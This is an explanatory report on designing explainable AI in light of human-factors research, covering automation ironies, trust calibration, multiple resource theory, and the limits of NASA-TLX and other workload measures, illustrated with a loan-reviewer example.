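# Cognitive workload and trust in automation as constraints on the design of explainable AI

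## Why an explanation can help or burden its user

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to their users. For instance, when a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, it might also show the loan officer a chart of the facts about the applicant that most influenced the recommendation. The designers hope the chart will help the officer judge when to follow the model and when to overrule it. But reading the chart takes time and concentration, and a plausible chart can make a bad recommendation look sound.

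Psychologists and engineers worked on this kind of problem long before machine learning, mostly with pilots and plant operators. Two of their concepts apply directly to explanations. Cognitive workload, or workload for short, is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. This report uses "aid" for any automated system that advises a person or acts under their supervision, from autopilots to language models.

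### Cockpits and control rooms

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the field that studies these matters. The usual definition, which appears in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics*, covers both the science of how people interact with the rest of a system and the profession that uses this science in design to improve people's well-being and the system's performance.

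The early history of engineering psychology is largely about whether to blame accidents on pilots or on the design of their equipment. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a lieutenant and the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, investigated why pilots of certain warplanes kept retracting the wheels instead of the flaps after landing. According to Roscoe's *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (1997), Chapanis saw at once that the two controls were side by side and nearly identical. On the C-47, where they were apart and worked differently, copilots never made the mistake. The wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of one control and a wedge on the other, and pilots of the modified planes stopped retracting their wheels by mistake. Four years later Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls. According to The Mobility Forum's *How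 Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), they started from the proposition that many accidents come from the way engineers design and place equipment, whereas the custom had been to leave accidents due to pilot error to the people in charge of selection, training and operations.

Displays can fail people just as levers can. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and that the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The panel showed the pressure and the temperature of the reactor coolant. Nothing on it showed directly that this pressure and this temperature together meant that the cooling water was turning into steam. So the operators had far too much information and still lacked the one conclusion they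 needed, and a hundred alarms make a poor setting in which to work it out. (The Commission also faulted their training and their written procedures.)

Automation does not take care of all this, because it still leaves work for a person. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

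People have trouble doing either well. Manual skill decays without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't get that time, and something is already wrong. Vigilance experiments had also shown that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

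Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, yet a person must check that it decides correctly. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in real time and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see what this assessment could be based on. She concluded that where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. This requirement is close to a specification for explainable AI, and she wrote it more than thirty years before the field had funding under that name.

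In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms the field uses for how people deal with automation. Use is voluntarily switching an automated system on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for how this affects the people who remain.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* cites two cases of misuse. The crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the plane into a crash. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced many of them to designers who ignore how rare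 the alarming condition is. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on one percent of the healthy checks, the operator will hear about 100 false alarms for every real one and will soon stop responding.

Misuse and disuse need opposite remedies. A display that raises users' trust would help in the paper mill, where operators trusted the automation too little, but would do harm on the bridge of the Royal Majesty, where the crew trusted it too much.

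### What explainable AI offers

Early AI systems reasoned by explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. Today's neural networks perform far better, but people cannot read their internal representations directly. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme to address this problem, and its launch did much to shape the field. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective researchers, Gunning (2016) listed questions a user would want to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

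In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha similarly define explainable AI as systems that can give a person their rationale, show their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven of the programme's teams worked on models and on explanation interfaces, the part of a display that shows the user why an aid gave an output or how sure it is. A twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha also note that, as the older systems had shown, a summary of a program's inner workings is not by itself an adequate explanation.

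DARPA wanted users to trust AI systems "appropriately", but much of the later literature did not distinguish this from trusting them more. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, noted that papers often justify explanations as a way to increase trust. Drawing on human factors research, they argued that the goal should instead be calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They also warned that excessive or irrelevant information can confuse people or needlessly add to their workload.

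Explanations come in several forms, which are easiest to compare on a single case. Say a model recommends refusing a loan to one applicant.

- A feature attribution gives each fact about the applicant a weight for its part in the output: her debts counted heavily towards refusal, her long employment slightly against it.
- An example-based explanation shows similar past applicants and what happened to their loans. *Comparables XAI* (2026) makes the case that lay users find examples easier than charts and logical rules, which researchers developed mainly for engineers and data scientists.
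- A rule states conditions that lead to the output, such as "refuse if debts exceed 40 percent of income and savings are below 1,000 dollars".
- A counterfactual explanation shows a change that would have reversed the output: with 3,000 dollars less debt, the model would have recommended approval. To find one, as *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) describes, an algorithm searches for a case close to the real one but on the other side of the model's decision boundary.
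- A confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to its own output, say 62 percent. It gives no reasons, yet *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a user study in which fuller explanations of single predictions did not significantly improve task performance over confidence scores alone.
- A language model can write the explanation as ordinary prose.

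Written explanations can be produced in very different ways and still read fluently. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) computed feature attributions with SHAP, a standard method, then had the language model GPT-4o turn the top three features into short sentences. In other systems, the language model writes the prediction and the reasons for it together, with no separate calculation behind the text.

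The other forms of explanation do not always report what the model did either. As Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of the field, explanations often come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. They argue that if the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the second. A user therefore faces two possible errors, a wrong output and an explanation that misdescribes how the model reached it.

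### A loan reviewer with 300 minutes

Consider a loan reviewer who has 300 minutes to decide 100 applications, each of which ends in approval or refusal. An aid gives a recommendation on every one. It is right on 80 of them. The reviewer, judging alone, is right on 70. (The numbers are invented, and "right" means the decision the bank would make if it knew everything about the case.)

Following the aid every time gives 80 right decisions and takes almost no time. Overruling it at every disagreement gives 70, because the final decisions are the reviewer's own. To beat 80, the reviewer has to overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones, which leaves little room for error because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones four to one. If the reviewer overrules 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of the 80 right ones, the total rises to 86. If the reviewer overrules 16 right ones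 instead of 4, it falls to 74, which is worse than following the aid every time.

Now attach an explanation to each recommendation, and suppose that it takes one minute to read. The explanations use up 100 of the 300 minutes, and the time for the application itself drops from three minutes to two. Whether that is a good trade depends on a claim with three premises:

1. People have limited attention.
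2. Reading an explanation, and working out what it implies, uses some of that attention.
3. An explanation is worth having only if it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

If all three hold, an explanation can describe the model accurately and please its readers but still leave them worse off than a recommendation alone would.

Few people would dispute the first two claims, but how much attention a particular explanation takes has to be measured. Readers do seem to limit the attention they give. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, 2026) presents a computer model of people using explanations, which chooses among reasoning strategies by weighing their usefulness against the time they take. The model matched people's decisions better than baseline machine-learning models did. It also reproduced the finding that people have more trouble recalling and applying decision-tree rules than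 feature weights, so the form of an explanation affects how much effort it takes to use.

The third premise is more open to attack, because explanations also benefit people other than the reviewer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) is about explanations for the person affected by an automated decision, who may want to understand it, contest it, or get a different result next time. A refused applicant can use the information about the 3,000 dollars whether or not it helps the reviewer. Engineers use explanations to debug models. The premise is only plausible for someone in the reviewer's position, who must decide whether to follow an output.

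An explanation that only persuades the reviewer to follow the aid more often could still do some good where the aid is the better judge. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against reading these results as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect. In a test with 320 people, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

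The bank could get the benefit of reviewers following the aid more often, and get it more easily, by telling them to accept every recommendation, but that would bring them no higher than 80. A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will never do better than the aid, however often they follow it, and will get worse if the aid starts to fail on a new kind of applicant. So the third premise holds, at least where the reviewer's job is to catch the aid's mistakes.

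Making an explanation as light as possible may limit what its user learns from it. Bainbridge raised this concern about displays for plant operators in 1983. Memory research suggested that people retain information better the more they process it for meaning, so she wondered how much operators would learn about a plant from a display so well matched to their thinking that they could take it in without thought. Such a display supports fast reactions but might not build the knowledge that operators need when conditions turn abnormal. This was speculation. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

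The loan reviewer faces both of these problems. A confidence score takes seconds to read, but checking whether a refusal is right may mean going through payslips and bank statements. If a thorough check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer can check 20 applications in the 300 minutes and has no time for the rest. Twenty recommendations are wrong, but the reviewer does not know which. An explanation that takes a minute to read and directs the reviewer to a doubtful income figure could save most of a 15-minute check, in which case the confidence score would be the wrong display to choose, even though it is easier to read.

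## What cognitive workload is and how it is measured

Reading an explanation takes the loan reviewer both time and mental effort. Counting minutes is convenient but misses the effort. A minute spent holding three income figures in mind while looking for a fourth is harder than a minute spent reading one plain sentence, and it leaves the reviewer less able to notice anything else. The concept of workload is meant to capture this difference. Researchers have never agreed on exactly what it means, and most user interface studies that report it rely on a single questionnaire.

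### Demand, capacity and effort

Definitions of workload draw on demand, capacity and effort. Demand is what the task requires. Capacity is how much attention and working memory (the small store that holds information while a person uses it) a person has available. Effort is how much of that capacity the person uses. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload from brain activity, traces the concept to the 1940s and places the relation between demand and capacity at the core of the many definitions since.

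*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of workload measurement in human-computer interaction (HCI), cites one definition by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who defines workload as the time a task requires divided by the time available. The loan reviewer has three minutes per application. If the file takes two minutes to read and the explanation takes one, the ratio is 1 and the reviewer has no time to spare. If the explanation takes a minute and a half, the ratio is 1.17, and the reviewer has to skim something or run late. The ratio doesn't account for how mentally demanding each minute is.

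Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), distinguishes demand below a person's capacity, which leaves something in reserve for surprises, from demand above it, which causes performance to break down. He adds that there is no single scale of demand on which to mark the boundary, which the field calls the "red line". The same explanatory chart might do no visible harm to a reviewer with time to spare but cause mistakes in one who is already at the limit, so a study with relaxed participants can miss those mistakes.

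### Adding text to a visual task

In 1973 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed an influential model of attention as a single pool that people divide among their tasks. The model does not explain why some pairs of tasks interfere with each other far more than other pairs of the same difficulty. Drivers, for instance, find it easier to listen to directions than to read them.

Wickens went through more than 50 studies of people doing two tasks at once and concluded that people have several partly separate pools. Multiple resource theory, as he named this account, distinguishes the pools along four dimensions:

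- Stage of processing: perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Code: spatial material uses different resources from words.
- Modality: hearing uses different resources from sight.
- Visual channel: focal vision, which people need for reading and recognising objects, uses different resources from ambient vision, which picks up movement and orientation across the whole visual field.

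Two tasks interfere more when they fall on the same side of more of these divisions. Wickens chose dimensions that correspond both to brain anatomy and to decisions designers make, such as choosing between speech and text or between graphs and digits.

He also describes a simple way to score the interference. Each task gets 0 points for demand if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each dimension on which the tasks overlap. The total runs from 0 to 8. Suppose an aid explains its advice to an air traffic controller watching aircraft on a map, or to a loan reviewer reading a file. The main task is difficult (2) and the explanation is easy (1), so demand is 3 in every case, but the overlap differs.

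| Main task | Explanation | Demand | Dimensions shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a map | Written | 3 | 3 (stage, modality, visual channel) | 6 |
| Watching a map | Spoken | 3 | 1 (stage) | 4 |
| Reading a file | Written | 3 | 4 (all) | 7 |
| Reading a file | Spoken | 3 | 2 (stage, code) | 5 |

By this scoring, a written explanation interferes with any visual task more than a spoken one does, and it interferes most with reading. A feature chart beside the controller's map would score 7, one point more than text, because chart and map are both spatial. However, Wickens notes that people can process different properties of one object together quite well, so colouring the aircraft symbol may interfere less than the score implies.

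The scores have had some success in predicting performance. Horrey and Wickens put drivers in a simulator on roads with three levels of demand and gave them a second task, presented by voice, on a head-up display or on a lower display. Across the nine combinations, the model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well drivers responded to hazards and 92 percent of the variation in the second task, though nine data points are not many. It predicted lane keeping badly. Drivers can hold a lane with ambient vision, which that version of the model left out, and they also put steering ahead of everything else. The score doesn't indicate which of the two tasks will suffer, and Wickens recommends it only for ranking designs, not for deciding whether performance will be acceptable.

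A more recent experiment suggests that speech has an advantage only under some conditions. In *Multitasking Tug-of-War* (El Iskandarani, Bolton and Riggs, 2025), people in virtual reality tracked a moving target while detecting signals that they either saw or heard. Doing both tasks at once impaired detection more when the signals came faster, whether people saw or heard them. When the signals were harder to tell from distractors, the impairment grew only for signals that people saw. Moving an explanation from text to speech may therefore help when users struggle to tell things apart by eye, but may do little when the information comes too fast. Speech also has drawbacks, since users can't skim it.

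The discussion so far concerns people who do two tasks at once. The air traffic controller can't look away from the map for long, so interference is the relevant concern. The loan reviewer can read the explanation first and the file afterwards, in which case the two hardly compete for the same resources at once. This takes extra time, and the reviewer has to remember the explanation while reading the file. Wickens is explicit that the "multiple" part of his theory adds little when the load comes from a single task, or when someone doing two tasks still has capacity to spare.

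### Difficulty, performance and cognitive load

Workload depends on the person doing a task as well as on the task's difficulty. Assessing an applicant with seasonal income may be routine for a reviewer with ten years' experience but take up a new reviewer's whole attention. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for all the outside influences that affect a person mentally, without implying harm, and "mental strain" for their immediate effect on that person. Surroundings also affect workload. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, give the example of students in a noisy classroom, who are likely to have a higher workload than students taking the same lesson in a quiet one.

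Performance is also a poor measure of workload, because people can maintain it as demand rises. They may try harder and get the same results under more strain. They may also lower their standards. For example, a reviewer short of time may stop opening the bank statements and still clear 100 applications. Equal accuracy with two interfaces therefore doesn't show equal workload. Performance can also affect how people rate their workload. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that failing at a task makes people feel it was more demanding, so if a study finds that people who saw explanations made more errors and reported higher workload, the errors may have caused the higher ratings.

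Too little demand, which researchers call underload, also causes problems. Bainbridge's plant operators, left to watch a quiet display, are an example. Many researchers assume that performance follows an inverted U, rising with workload up to some middle level and then falling. Malleable attentional resource theory, one of the many theories Longo and colleagues catalogue, proposes a reason for the low end. It holds that a person's capacity shrinks when a task demands little, so they have less available when something happens. If that is right, a designer who removes all the work from a monitoring job could make the operator worse at it. However, extra reading may not keep operators alert, since they are likely to stop paying attention to an explanation that appears every ten seconds and never matters.

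The term people most often confuse with workload is cognitive load. John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in educational psychology, to explain how teaching materials can get in the way of learning. The theory has three components:

- Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the matter itself. For the loan reviewer, it is the way that debts, income and repayment terms bear on one another.
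- Extraneous load comes from the presentation. A chart that labels its bars "DTI_12M_adj" and keeps the legend on another screen imposes a good deal of it.
- Germane load is the effort that goes into learning, for example into working out what kind of applicant the model tends to get wrong.

Psychologists disagree about the third component, germane load, which some regard as identical to intrinsic load (Kosch, Karolus and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on Measuring Cognitive Workload in Human-Computer Interaction*).

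Researchers disagree about whether "cognitive load" and "mental workload" mean different things. Kosch and colleagues use the terms as synonyms because HCI researchers do. *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate* also treats them as interchangeable, on the ground that there is no clear formal evidence of a difference. Babaei and colleagues advise against this. The theories behind the terms have different origins, and research on how the two relate suggests that the relationship is more complicated than simple equivalence.

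The distinction between extraneous and germane load is useful for designing explanations even if psychologists abandon it. Designers want to minimize extraneous load, but germane load may be the reason for providing an explanation in the first place. Bainbridge, for example, worried that operators would learn little from a display they could absorb without thought. An overall workload score combines the two kinds of load, so if it rises when a team adds explanations, the explanations may be cluttered or the readers may be learning something.

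In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the components of cognitive load in real work. They recruited 34 finance professionals to value a company with the help of GPT-4o, broke the task into subtasks, and used software to estimate load from the transcripts. They treated messages that involved many interacting parts of the problem as signs of intrinsic load, and messages that jumped around or strayed from the topic as signs of extraneous load. Both kinds of load were associated with lower-quality work, but the association was about three times as strong for extraneous load. The estimates are proxies, as Lepine and colleagues stress, and describe the conversation rather than the participants' mental states. A professional who was lost from the start could also have produced both a rambling transcript and a weak valuation. Still, the result points to extraneous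 load, the component that designers can influence.

### Is workload real?

Xie and Salvendy wrote in a review that "nobody seems to know what mental workload is". Longo and colleagues later collected 68 definitions of it, which Babaei and colleagues cite as evidence of disarray. Some definitions are about the task, some about the person's effort and some about the gap between required and available capacity. Longo and colleagues then proposed a definition intended to include the others. It describes workload as the degree to which a task activates a limited pool of mental resources over time, and it also includes the environment, the situation, the operator's characteristics, effort and attention. A definition with that many parts is hard to use as a basis for measurement.

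Some critics think the trouble lies deeper than wording. Dekker and Woods in 2002, and then Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that several of the field's favourite concepts are folk models, meaning everyday ideas in scientific dress. Dekker and Hollnagel found three faults in such models. They replace one label with another where they should break a large idea into measurable parts, nothing could prove them false, and people stretch them to situations they were never meant for. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to stop checking automation that usually works. It is easy to build the same case against workload. An investigator says that a pilot missed a warning because of high workload, and when asked how they know the workload was high, points to the missed warning. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less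 attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people observably do. (Twenty years later Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, widened the attack to the field's whole habit of treating people as components.)

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of workload, trust in automation and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening in a task and what will happen next). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three and argued that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiology and ratings, model it computationally, and distinguish it from performance. They also rejected the criticism that claims about these concepts cannot be proven false.

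They have the stronger argument on that last point. Multiple resource theory made a definite prediction about lane keeping in the simulator, and the prediction failed, which could not have happened if the concept were circular. Investigators can still fall into the circular reasoning the critics describe, but they can avoid it by measuring workload separately from the error it is supposed to explain.

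The reply leaves open whether the separate measures all measure the same thing. Babaei and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. Creativity is a hypothetical construct, meaning that psychologists suppose it exists, cannot observe it directly, and expect different tests of it to agree. Hunger can serve as an intervening variable, which summarises the link between hours without food and how much someone eats. If workload is like creativity, then questionnaires, heart rate and reaction times should rise and fall together. If it is only a summary, each measure has its own meaning, and a score on one cannot be used to infer the others. The measures often disagree, which counts in favour of the second view, though Babaei and colleagues allow that workload could instead be real and have several dimensions. Either way, a claim that an explanation "reduces workload" is incomplete without the measure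 used.

### How NASA-TLX works

The measure is usually NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published it in 1988 after three years of research on the workload of pilots and others. It has six scales, and people answer it after finishing a task. The original procedure goes like this:

1. The person looks at the six scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload of this task. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5. The weights always add up to 15.
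2. The person rates the task on each scale, on a line with 21 marks running from 0 to 100 in steps of five.
3. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products and divides by 15.

Say a reviewer has just finished a batch of loan applications with explanations attached.

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving did the task need? | 70 | 5 | 350 |
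| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it need? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work for that result? | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged did you feel? | 55 | 1 | 55 |

The products add up to 920, and 920 divided by 15 is 61.3. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives 300 divided by 6, or 50. This version is called Raw TLX. The reviewer's two scores for the same experience differ by more than 11 points, largely because the weights remove the low rating for physical demand.

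Babaei and colleagues call the weighting obsolete. Hart and Staveland introduced it to reduce differences between people, but a later analysis by Nygren found that averaging alone had produced the improvement. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Someone who ranks the scales consistently must give the top one a third of the total weight and the bottom one nothing, however much either mattered. Raw TLX is therefore now the usual recommendation. It can be less sensitive in studies of explanations, because it counts all scales equally and physical demand stays near its minimum when nearly everyone sits at a screen. If a new chart raises the reviewer's mental demand by 12 points and changes nothing else, the raw score rises by only 2, while the weighted score rises by 4 if the reviewer ranks mental demand first.

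Neither number means much by itself. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores centred on 42, and another of 237 papers in which they ranged from about 6 to 88. People in two samples who only had to wait still scored 12.0 and 14.8. Research by Estes found an S-shaped relationship between scores and workload, so equal steps on the scale don't correspond to equal steps in workload, and a score of 80 doesn't mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

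The layout of the form also affects the results. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper, pointed out that researchers have no standard design for the scales and no standard practice for rounding the marks people make on them, either of which may bias their findings. Taylor's doctoral dissertation, *Tipping the Scales* (2026), found that response format and rounding both significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format might affect which results come out as significant. An earlier experiment found that people rated the same task higher on a computer than on paper.

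Taylor also confirmed that people misread the performance scale, because it runs from good to poor while the other five run from low to high. Suppose the reviewer above felt fairly successful but took the high end of the scale to mean success, and marked 60 where they meant 40. The raw score becomes 53.3 and the weighted score 64.0. This error shifts the raw score by about three points, more than the new chart did.

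### What happened when researchers checked

Babaei and colleagues studied how researchers use the NASA-TLX questionnaire in papers at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. They found 270 full papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured workload, and all but two used NASA-TLX. They then closely examined a random sample of 75 papers.

The papers used 22 different terms for what the questionnaire measures, from "workload" to "difficulty". Only 16 stated which version they scored, with 14 using Raw TLX and two using the weighted version. Fourteen altered the scales, for instance by cutting them to seven points. Twenty compared the scales one by one without calculating an overall score, and two used only the mental demand scale, which measures the task rather than its effect on the person. Several papers had no research question about workload and seem to have included the questionnaire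 because reviewers expect it. A sample of 75 papers gives only rough estimates for the whole conference, but these differences are a good reason not to compare NASA-TLX scores across papers.

They also ran an online experiment to test whether the questionnaire could detect a deliberate difference in task difficulty. Groups of letters lit up in turn, and participants typed sentences by pressing the space bar when the right group was lit. Some participants did an easy version, with each group lit for 1,000 milliseconds, and others did a hard version, at 500 milliseconds. Everyone did the typing task twice, once after an easy memory task and once after a hard one, and rated only the typing. They filled in Raw TLX and the newer Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which has 17 scales derived from Wickens's kind of theory. The analysis covered 98 people.

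In the hard version, people let about twice as many groups go by for each character (11.81 against 5.64). The average Raw TLX score was 48 for the hard version and 52 for the easy one. This difference was in the wrong direction and well within chance. The newer questionnaire didn't detect the difference in difficulty either. The two questionnaires correlated at only 0.23, although measures of the same thing should correlate strongly. Raw TLX correlated with typing performance at −0.23, which is far too weak to predict anyone's results. The six scales were reasonably consistent with one another, however. The memory task beforehand did not distort the ratings, but a questionnaire that detects nothing would also show no distortion.

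Babaei and colleagues say that one experiment cannot invalidate a scale, and this one has two limitations. Each participant saw only one version of the typing task and had nothing to compare it with, so a score of 50 may mean "about normal for an odd online experiment". Ratings from people who try both versions should be more sensitive. Also, of the 188 people who started, 100 finished, and if the hard version drove more people away, those who stayed were the ones who coped.

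The difference in difficulty may also have been smaller than it looks. Each character took an average of 5.64 steps at 1,000 milliseconds a step, or 5.6 seconds, and 11.81 steps at 500 milliseconds, or 5.9 seconds. These averages correspond to about 2.1 and 2.0 words per minute. People in the hard condition missed more chances but got new ones twice as often, so they typed at nearly the same speed. Babaei and colleagues thought it unlikely that the two versions were too similar, because earlier work had found more errors at faster rates. But someone who types equally slowly in either condition might reasonably report the same workload.

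Even on a generous reading, the experiment is a reason for caution in interpreting studies of explanations. It had 98 people, while the typical CHI study has around 20. If a study with 20 people finds no difference in NASA-TLX scores between an interface with explanations and one without, the explanations may still add workload.

### Measures other than asking

Longo and colleagues sort workload measures into three classes: people's own reports, performance on the task, and signals from the body. They found that researchers have rarely used all three together.

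A secondary task measures the capacity that the main task leaves unused. The reviewer works through applications and also presses a button whenever a tone sounds. If the response takes 400 milliseconds with a confidence score on the screen and 520 with a written explanation (invented numbers), the written explanation has left less spare capacity. The method has an objective scale and detects effort that accuracy does not show. But it also changes the workload it measures, because the reviewer now has two tasks and may neglect either. And if multiple resource theory is right, a secondary task mainly detects competition for the resources it uses. Listening for a tone uses few of the same resources as reading, so it could miss a purely verbal burden that a task with spoken words would reveal.

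The body responds to mental work in several ways, and sensors can measure these responses without interrupting the task. Kosch and colleagues describe this as the main appeal of physiological measures for HCI, because researchers can track how workload changes within a task and build interfaces that adapt to it.

When people think hard, their pupils begin to widen slightly within about a second, but pupils respond much more strongly to light. A white panel of text on a dark screen will shrink the reader's pupils whatever its contents, so a fair comparison of workload needs displays of equal brightness. Surprise and emotion also widen the pupils.

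Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to fall during sustained mental effort. The heart beats only about once a second, so a stable estimate requires several minutes of recording. Breathing, talking, posture and anxiety also affect heart-rate variability.

EEG records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. When people work harder mentally, theta waves usually grow stronger over the front of the head and alpha waves grow weaker towards the back. EEG tracks moment-to-moment changes better than the other measures in this section. However, eye movements, including those made while reading, and tensed muscles produce larger electrical signals than the brain does, so researchers have to filter these out and average over many trials.

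Response time is the easiest measure to collect, since the software can log it without anyone noticing, but it is also the hardest to interpret. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on an explanation may be struggling with it, learning from it or thinking about something else, and one who spends two seconds may have found it clear or ignored it.

### Why the measures disagree

Different measures of workload can disagree, as an early experiment shows. Derrick and Wickens, in *A Multiple Processing Resource Explanation of the Subjective Dimensions of Operator Workload*, compared people doing two identical tasks at once with people doing two different tasks that drew on separate resources. Performance was reliably better with the different tasks, but ratings of difficulty did not distinguish the two arrangements, and heart measures indicated a higher workload with the different tasks. Each measure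 alone would have supported a different conclusion about which arrangement was more demanding.

Multiple resource theory suggests a way to reconcile these results. Two different tasks draw on more pools of mental resources than two similar tasks do, so the body mobilises more resources in total. Different tasks also compete less for any one pool, so performance holds up. A workload rating describes the whole experience with one number, so these two effects may cancel out.

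Measures can also disagree without any of them being faulty, because they reflect workload over different periods. Xie and Salvendy distinguish workload at a given instant from its peak, its average and the total that builds up over a task. A rating given afterwards is influenced by all of these in unknown proportions, whereas pupil size tracks workload at a given instant and heart-rate variability tracks an average over minutes. An explanation that briefly confuses someone during an otherwise easy half hour will therefore affect each measure differently. The measures also capture different parts of the definition of workload. Performance on a secondary task reflects spare capacity, physiological signals reflect how hard the person is working, and ratings are partly influenced by how well people think they did.

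### An explanation that takes five seconds to read

Most of these methods struggle to measure the workload of reading an explanation because people read explanations so quickly. If the loan reviewer glances at a confidence score for five seconds during a three-minute application, the glance takes up less than 3 percent of the time, but a NASA-TLX rating at the end covers the whole application. If the rating changes when the score is shown, the most likely reason is that the score changed what the reviewer did next, such as opening the bank statements to investigate a low figure. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure the workload of reading the explanation. Heart-rate variability has the same problem and can only compare long stretches of work.

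Reading time is a suitable measure for something as brief as reading one explanation. An eye tracker records it most precisely, but software can estimate it if the reviewer has to click to open the explanation. Reading time alone is ambiguous, so it helps to also ask the reviewer a question about each case. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment is short enough for this because it is a one-question rating that people can answer repeatedly during a task. Filling in six scales after every application would itself be a burden.

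Reaction times to a tone played while the explanation is on the screen can show whether reading it uses up spare capacity, but the study needs enough cases to average over because a single reaction time is mostly noise. Pupil size is also fast enough if brightness is kept equal and the pupil has a second or two to respond. EEG could work in a laboratory with many repetitions. For long conversations with a language model, where there may be no separate explanation to time, the transcript method of Lepine and colleagues estimates workload for every turn without interrupting anyone, although it measures the text rather than the reader.

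## What trust in automation is and when it is calibrated

An explanation takes effort to read, so it should improve the way its reader uses the aid. Researchers usually describe that improvement in terms of trust. But a loan reviewer can follow a recommendation without trusting the aid, or overrule one despite trusting it, so studies that infer trust from these decisions are hard to interpret.

### Trust, reliance, trustworthiness and self-confidence

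Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The person expects the aid to help, but can't be sure that it will and stands to lose something if it doesn't. A reviewer therefore doesn't need trust to use an aid whose output they can check at a glance, or one whose mistakes have no consequences.

Some of the older definitions that Lee and See collected treat trust as a willingness to depend on someone, and others treat it as the act of depending. To keep these apart, they borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. That gives four things to distinguish:

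- Trust is an attitude towards the aid.
- Reliance is behaviour: following the aid's output or leaving a task to it.
- Trustworthiness is a property of the aid, namely how well it actually serves the user's goals in the situation at hand. It stays the same when the user's opinion changes.
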